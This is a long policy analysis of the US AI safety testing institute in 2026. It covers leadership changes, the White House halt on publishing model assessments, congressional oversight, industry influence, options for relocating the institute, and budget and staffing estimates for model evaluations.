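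Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to explain the change by 9 November. In the letter, published by Wyden's office (2026), he cited the Information Quality Act, which requires agencies to maintain the objectivity and integrity of the information they share with the public. The act is not much help to the institute, because it does not cover reports that are never released. Wyden also cited Trump's order on "gold standard science", which the president can change or ignore.

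The loss of the Commerce rule may matter less than it seems. The rule was still in force in June 2026, but it did not prevent White House officials from stopping the institute's reports that month. The officials could have argued that they acted for security reasons rather than political ones. H.R. 9363 would not have prevented this either, because it allows the director to publish evaluations but does not require the director to do so.

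### Three changes of leader

CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. The institute had faced a more serious threat on the first day of Trump's term, when the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who include most recent hires and have little job protection. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, virtually everyone at the institute was probationary. The institute's staff were not fired, but they learned how easily they could lose their jobs.

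In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realized he used to work for Anthropic. Some officials thought the decision came from the administration's feud with that company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

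Chris Fall took over within about a week. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was later a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A department official said his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce expected to name a permanent one "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by the time of the AP report in November, and appears not to have done so by early December.

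Raman is the institute's acting head and also runs all of NIST, which leaves less time for the institute. The arrangement also removes a step from the chain of command. If the head of NIST objected to something a separate director wanted to publish, the director could at least argue the point and could resign in protest.

### The halt in publication

About a week after Trump signed his June order on classified cyber tests, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told the institute to halt its public model assessments while the agencies put the order into effect, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. The institute kept testing models and sharing results within the government. White House officials had also made it take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

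Cairncross works in the White House and is outside the formal chain of command between the institute and Lutnick. Some administration officials resented his growing influence and thought Trump's order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing. Others in the government saw the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more control over testing.

The institute seems to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models, but AP's November report that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. It published assessments of two Chinese models in July, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the Kimi K3 assessment, on 23 July, appears to be the last. The institute also helped issue the incident practices in October, and NIST was still taking comments on its uplift guidance in late November. Officials have not publicly explained why the two July reports were exceptions.

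There was a reasonable case for a short pause. The June order created a second testing process, and a developer could have received a public verdict from one office and a secret one from another. A report on a model's hacking skill might also help attackers choose their tools. But the White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the testing framework, so by then the reported reason for the pause mostly no longer applied.

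AP writes that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but does not name the members who asked. Five Democratic senators sent a letter on 3 August about a related problem, the unexplained limits on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

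Commerce has a poor record of answering such letters. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) gives her new deadline as 6 November. The document does not mention the institute, but her committee oversees NIST. Neither Lofgren nor Wyden appears to have received a public reply. As a member of the minority, Lofgren could not compel answers, but Democratic-led committees will be able to issue subpoenas once the party controls the House in January.

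In the meantime, Americans have had to rely on the British institute for some information about American models, such as its December results on OpenAI's Astra models.

### Reporting to the White House

The Information reported in October, in an account relayed by CNA, that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the institute six months earlier. That would explain how Cairncross could give it instructions in June. The White House now planned to bring over three senior institute officials, who would report to the two men. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce.

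AP gave a similar but vaguer account in November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had asked institute officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP did not say which one, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute. The Information had relied on a current White House official and a senior Commerce official, so the two reports seem to rest on different sources. The White House therefore probably now directs some of the institute's work, though how much is unclear.

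An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. If an order moved the institute into Kratsios's office, members of Congress could read the order and question him about it at the House committee hearings where he already testifies. Without an order, outsiders can't tell whether he only receives the institute's findings or can also change them. When a report fails to appear, Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios and Cairncross can each say that the decision was someone else's.

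### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, another body with a claim on the same subject. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three deputies on the force run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering, so none of the four comes from Commerce. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

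The force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force's charter reportedly also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such reports are now voluntary.

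At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that the force had also set out a way to make sure companies carry out the White House accord. The institute tests models for most of these risks and already works with the companies. The force may well ask for the institute's data, but public accounts don't describe a defined role for the institute.

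Democrats doubted that the force would lead to enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan said the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The institute also lacks such a strategy.

### Politicized findings, or more influence?

According to AP, critics of the institute's move toward the White House fear that officials will alter or mute its findings, perhaps to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and possibly more money.

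The Fable episode gives the second view some support. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, yet the results had little effect on the decision. Bessent, Wiles and several business leaders had more influence. If a respected tester had been present, someone could have asked whether other models could do what Fable had done. Anthropic says eight other models could. Funding is less certain, because Congress sets the institute's budget and a president can only ask for an increase.

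So far there is public evidence of delay and of people being removed, but not of anyone altering the institute's findings.

Officials can mislead the public by choosing which accurate reports to release. Suppose the institute tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious fault in four of each. If the White House releases only the reports on the Chinese models, every published figure is correct, but readers will think that only Chinese models have the fault. Both assessments published after the June instruction were of Chinese models, as were the institute's main reports in the year before it. The pattern therefore began before the halt, but the halt made it harder to correct.

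Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told AP that the choice of leaders for the force treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive secrecy. He worries that this will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection to secrecy is stronger than his concern about neglected subjects, since the force's report is supposed to cover civil liberties.

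Britain's experience suggests that an institute can have influence at the top of government and still publish. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute publishes results that embarrass powerful companies. An institute's freedom to publish depends on who can stop a report. In Washington, White House officials have had that power since June, with no publicly known limits.

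### Industry as the second threat

AI companies could also influence the institute's findings, mainly because it depends on them for access to their models. A developer that dislikes a published result can offer less testing time or a less complete model for the next evaluation, and the institute cannot challenge this in court.

The institute's early record is encouraging. In November 2024 it published unflattering results on Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic kept cooperating. But since the joint report on o1 that December, its full public assessments have concerned Chinese models, which it can download without permission. Outsiders cannot tell whether this reflects deference to American companies, confidentiality terms or instructions from senior officials. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the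 British institute found and none from the American one. The comparison reflects poorly on the American institute, although its testers, who found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, may have found others that the companies did not credit to them.

Staff who move between companies and the institute are a more familiar concern. Few people outside the developers have built or tested frontier models, so the institute has to hire from those companies. Paul Christiano, for example, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before he joined, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Someone who expects to return to a developer might write a gentler report on it without meaning to be dishonest.

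Burns's removal was a poor answer to this problem. If past work for a developer disqualified people, Christiano would have had to leave too, but Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety after Burns had gone. A general rule would be fairer. For example, it could bar recruits from evaluating their former employer for two years and require them to sell any shares in AI companies. The institute would be short of people for some tests, but that would do less harm than losing a director after four days.

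The consortium gives companies a third way to influence the institute. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes how civil society lost influence there. At the first planning workshop, in November 2023, Oduro asked for concerns such as discrimination to be part of every working group. Instead, the one proposed group on society and technology became a group on safety and security. Oduro also contrasts the institute's role as industry's main point of contact with its earlier mission of working with academics and civil society. The change was less sharp than this contrast suggests, given the wording of Biden's 2024 memorandum. The consortium is probably the weakest of the three channels, since it also includes universities, unions and nonprofits and is not known to approve test results.

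The motives behind company support for the institute are unclear. OpenAI discussed with officials the importance of preserving the institute's power, and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, praised its sophisticated testing. OpenAI may value competent testers, or it may prefer them to spy agencies that could slow a release. At least in June, OpenAI was defending the institute against the White House, so developers and the White House do not always push the institute in the same direction.

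A move to the White House would not remove industry's influence, because companies have allies there too. David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's first AI czar, now serves on the president's technology advisory council and is an outside participant in the force.

### Where the institute could sit

Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the institute out of Commerce, according to Transformer's sources. They worry that a department whose main mission is economic growth will put safety second. H.R. 9363 only permits a study of new homes within Commerce. The table compares five possible homes.

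| Home | Independence | Secrecy | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | No legal protection, but a long habit of neutral measurement | Open by tradition, with some classified work | Measurement, standards and the existing team | Through Commerce to Congress |
| Separate Commerce agency | A stronger voice for its head, under the same secretary | Much the same as at NIST | Would lose close contact with NIST's laboratories | Could have a Senate-confirmed head |
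| Energy Department | Laboratories some distance from politics, but partnerships with AI companies | Much work is classified | Nuclear and biological science, supercomputers | Through the energy secretary to Congress |
| Intelligence agencies | Little need for companies' goodwill, but close to the president | Highest | Hacking and foreign threats | Mostly closed hearings |
| Independent commission | Fixed terms and members from both parties, though with weaker protection from dismissal | Could publish votes and dissents | Would have to recruit or absorb the institute | Senate confirmation and direct reports to Congress |

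As a separate agency inside Commerce, the institute would be less independent than it sounds. The Census Bureau is such an agency, and it has its own statutory duties to keep its data impartial. But in August it published an unsigned report on voting by noncitizens, and NPR found that the team behind the report had ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The institute would answer to the same secretary as the bureau, under the same weakened integrity policy.

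Of the alternatives, the Energy Department has the best expertise, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put mandatory testing there. Its national laboratories already do secret weapons work, and it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. That agreement would help with large tests, but it would also make the department a partner of the companies it tested. Moving testing there would not necessarily make the testers more accountable. In October Lofgren sent Energy Secretary Chris Wright much the same complaint about unanswered requests as she had sent Lutnick.

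The intelligence agencies would add the most on cyber threats but publish the least. Some lawmakers have also considered housing the institute in the Pentagon, where a recent case shows what can happen to public reports in a security department. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must by law post its annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office took down every public report, including ones that had been available for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from them. That worry is plausible, but the same argument would justify hiding almost any test result. The department had also cut the office's staff by about 74 percent.

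A commission would offer the most independence on paper. Its members could serve staggered terms, so no president could replace them all at once, and a member who disagreed with a decision to withhold a report could say so publicly. But after the *Slaughter* case, a president may be able to dismiss them anyway. The FTC is formally an independent commission, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force.

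Senate confirmation, which a commission or a separate agency could have for its leaders, also has both benefits and drawbacks. CISA has had no confirmed director during Trump's second term. According to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*, several senators blocked Trump's first nominee, including Wyden, who did so to make CISA release a report on telecommunications security. The nominee withdrew in April, and by late October Wyden still did not have the public version he wanted.

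Keeping the institute at NIST with better rules therefore looks better than moving it, at least while its main work is measurement. Congress could require the institute to publish a summary of each completed evaluation within, for example, 90 days of a model's release. An official who wanted to withhold part of a summary would have to send a signed, written reason to the committees that oversee NIST. The rule would need an exception for company secrets, and it would not stop an administration willing to break it. The Pentagon broke a similar law, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could cite that law when they demanded an explanation. The members of Congress asking about the institute's missing reports have no such requirement to cite.

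## How much money and staff does the job need?

Requiring the institute to publish its evaluations would achieve little if it had too few staff to carry them out. Congress has given it about $10 million a year. Lawmakers of both parties consider that too little and propose between $15 million and $100 million. Representative Obernolte, who wants $100 million, concedes that nobody yet knows how much is right.

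### Ten million dollars or fifty-five?

For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, the instructions that accompanied the spending law provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" for the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Some accounts mistakenly credit the institute with the full $55 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, in a letter asking House appropriators for more money, also counted the $10 million as part of the $55 million. The figures are in an explanatory statement and not in the law itself, but the text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives that statement the usual weight in deciding how agencies divide the money.

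The institute also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The table adds the figures from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and the House's plan for 2027.

| Fiscal year | The institute | All of NIST's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $51 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $56 million |
| 2027, president's request | $27 million | $73 million |
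| 2027, House Appropriations Committee | Up to $15 million | No total given |

Transformer puts the institute's funding in 2026 at about $15 million. It adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' computer systems. If the institute has to repay the loan from later budgets, the extra money is only an advance on those budgets.

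The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain differ, even though they imply similar British budgets. AP's figure of about one-eighth of the British budget implies about $80 million for the British institute. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the American one, which implies just under $90 million if the American total is $15 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff, so it has nearly twice as much to spend per employee.

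The institute has a staffing problem as well as a lack of money. In fiscal 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI, and it employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 81 AI positions. It carried most of the unspent money into 2026. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and the 2025 federal hiring freeze probably explains part of the shortfall. Still, an agency that cannot fill its existing posts would struggle to use a sudden large increase in funding.

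NIST also has little to spare from its other work. Its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that funding for its laboratory programs, excluding projects requested by members of Congress, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in fiscal 2026. The agency planned to protect AI and a few other priorities and cut elsewhere.

### What Congress could permit and what it would pay

An authorization permits Congress to fund a program up to a stated sum, and an appropriation provides the money. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for six fiscal years, or $120 million in total. If it became law, the institute would have no more to spend until appropriators acted, and they could again provide only $10 million. Congress can also appropriate money for the institute without passing a law to establish it, as it has every year since 2024.

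The House Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide the institute with up to $15 million in fiscal 2027, but that money would also have to pay for a new grant program on securing AI chips and verifying where they are. The committee did not say how large the grants should be. If they came to $5 million, the institute would have at most $10 million left, no more than it had before. For comparison, the same report sets aside up to $8 million to help train firefighters, police and other first responders to fly drones.

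President Trump asked for more than the House committee offered. His $27 million request would add $16 million to an existing base that NIST puts at $11 million. It was the only program increase in a budget that would otherwise have cut NIST's funding by more than half, partly by ending those congressional projects. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST expected the increase to raise the number of reports it publishes on frontier models in 2027 from four to eight, but White House officials halted such reports in June.

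Obernolte has argued for $100 million a year, the sum in the Great American AI Act draft. When the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, he called $20 million "insufficient" for the duties in his own bill and offered an amendment to raise it, which he then withdrew. Lofgren said she would have supported him. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored more than $20 million but did not want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he had called it important to fund the center adequately.

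Transformer's sources say a House rule also kept the bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, currently $20 million. According to Transformer, the rule stopped the larger sum before anyone formally introduced it, but Roll Call and FedScoop say that Obernolte offered his amendment and withdrew it. Either way, the $20 million reflects a budget ceiling, not an estimate of what the work would cost. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the institute do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better".

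None of these sums was law in early December. A stopgap was funding the government largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, and the Senate had passed none of its regular spending bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The White House budget office was preparing for an extension to 31 March, with exceptions for programs that could not wait. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists a moon program, submarines and missile defense among the exceptions, but not the institute.

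By 31 March half of the fiscal year will have passed, and at last year's rate the institute would have received about $5 million. Even if Congress then granted the full $27 million, the institute would have six months to spend the remaining $22 million, and it could not hire and train people that fast.

### Recruiting people who can earn more elsewhere

The president's request includes 34 new posts and lists their salaries. Senior scientists and cyber specialists would earn either $143,913 or $169,279. Pay for most civil servants is normally capped at just under $200,000. Leading AI developers often pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. Kratsios told Obernolte in July that the experts the institute needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

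H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary bypass the usual rules on hiring and pay for technical experts. The bill would cap their pay at the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. That would narrow the pay gap, and some people would accept the remaining loss to do this work. Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would cost about $6 million a year with benefits, which is 30 percent of a $20 million budget but 60 percent of a $10 million one.

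The bill caps these appointments at 15. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it. The wording also needs fixing, because the cap applies to everyone the secretary appoints "under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the general power to hire the center's staff. Read literally, it would limit the whole center to 15 new appointments, though the sponsors almost certainly meant it to cover only the experts.

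Kratsios favors tours of duty, in which a specialist works for the government for a limited time and then returns to a company or university. A researcher might accept a pay cut for two years but not for a career. But if a team of 30 served two-year tours, the institute would have to replace 15 people every year, and each newcomer would need time to get a security clearance and learn the tests. The institute has already lost three leaders since the start of 2025, AP reports other departures, and the White House reportedly plans to take three more senior officials.

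Short tours also make conflicts of interest harder to manage. H.R. 9363 has no special rule for recruits from developers, but general federal ethics law would bar them from official work that affects their own finances, so a recruit might have to sell shares in a former employer. Executive branch rules also generally bar new employees from working on matters involving a former employer for a year, or half of a two-year tour, unless an ethics official approves an exception. A two-year ban would prevent a former OpenAI engineer from testing OpenAI models at any point in such a tour.

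### What one evaluation might cost

The institute has not published the cost of an evaluation. A rough budget for one thorough study of a frontier model, with tests in several fields and comparisons with other models, might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people for three months, at $250,000 per person per year | $750,000 |
| Computing | 2,000 tasks, ten attempts at each, one million tokens per attempt, $5 per million tokens, for the new model and three others | $400,000 |
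| Outside experts | 15 specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking, 100 hours each at $200 an hour | $300,000 |
| Total | | $1.45 million |

The pay is based on official figures. The 34 salaries in the request average about $146,000, and benefits at the rate NIST used bring that to $200,000. The remaining $50,000 per person, for offices, equipment and secure computers, is an assumption, as is everything else in the table. The budget leaves out experiments that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, which could cost far more.

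Computing is the least certain cost. An agent on a long task rereads its own record at every step, so it can use far more than a million tokens. At ten million tokens per attempt, computing would cost $4 million and the whole evaluation about $5 million. Developers could lower the bill by letting the institute use their models for free, but that would make the institute more dependent on the companies it tests.

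Many of the institute's tests must be smaller than this. Its appropriations for fiscal 2024 to 2026 total $30 million, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even if it had spent every dollar on them, they would have averaged less than $750,000 each.

### How many models each budget would cover

Suppose that half of the institute's money goes to evaluations and the other half to standards, new tests, advice to agencies and management. The next table shows how many full evaluations the institute could complete a year if each one cost $1.45 million, half that or twice that.

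| Annual budget | At $725,000 each | At $1.45 million each | At $2.9 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| $20 million | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| $100 million | 68 | 34 | 17 |

NIST's own plans are a partial check on the middle column. At that column's cost per evaluation, $11 million would pay for nearly four evaluations and $27 million for nine. NIST promised four published reports with the smaller budget and eight with the larger, but the institute does much of its testing without publishing.

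The need is probably greater than either number. If the five American developers with agreements each released three major models a year, and the institute also studied five Chinese models, it would have 20 to evaluate. The evaluations would cost $29 million. The total would be $58 million if everything else cost the same amount, or $39 million if the other duties cost a flat $10 million. On these assumptions, $20 million is too little for full coverage and $100 million is more than the institute needs, unless computing costs rise sharply or Congress gives it new duties such as licensing auditors.

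With a budget of $10 million or $20 million, the institute would have to neglect some of its work, most likely the work without deadlines. Pre-release tests are due by the developer's release date. The House Appropriations Committee wants NIST to produce a security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days of the spending bill's enactment. There is no deadline for building harder tests, rechecking models after release or writing up results for the public.

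Neglecting new tests would do the most damage in the long run, because models soon master the old ones. Published reports would suffer sooner. With four reports a year, the institute could not publish one on each of the five American developers, let alone on the Chinese models that have taken up most of its public work so far.

With a budget of $100 million, the institute would run short of people before it ran short of money. Thirty-four evaluations would take 102 staff-years, more than the 93 positions NIST had for all its AI work in 2026. It would therefore make sense to lift the cap on expert hires at the start and raise the budget over several years.
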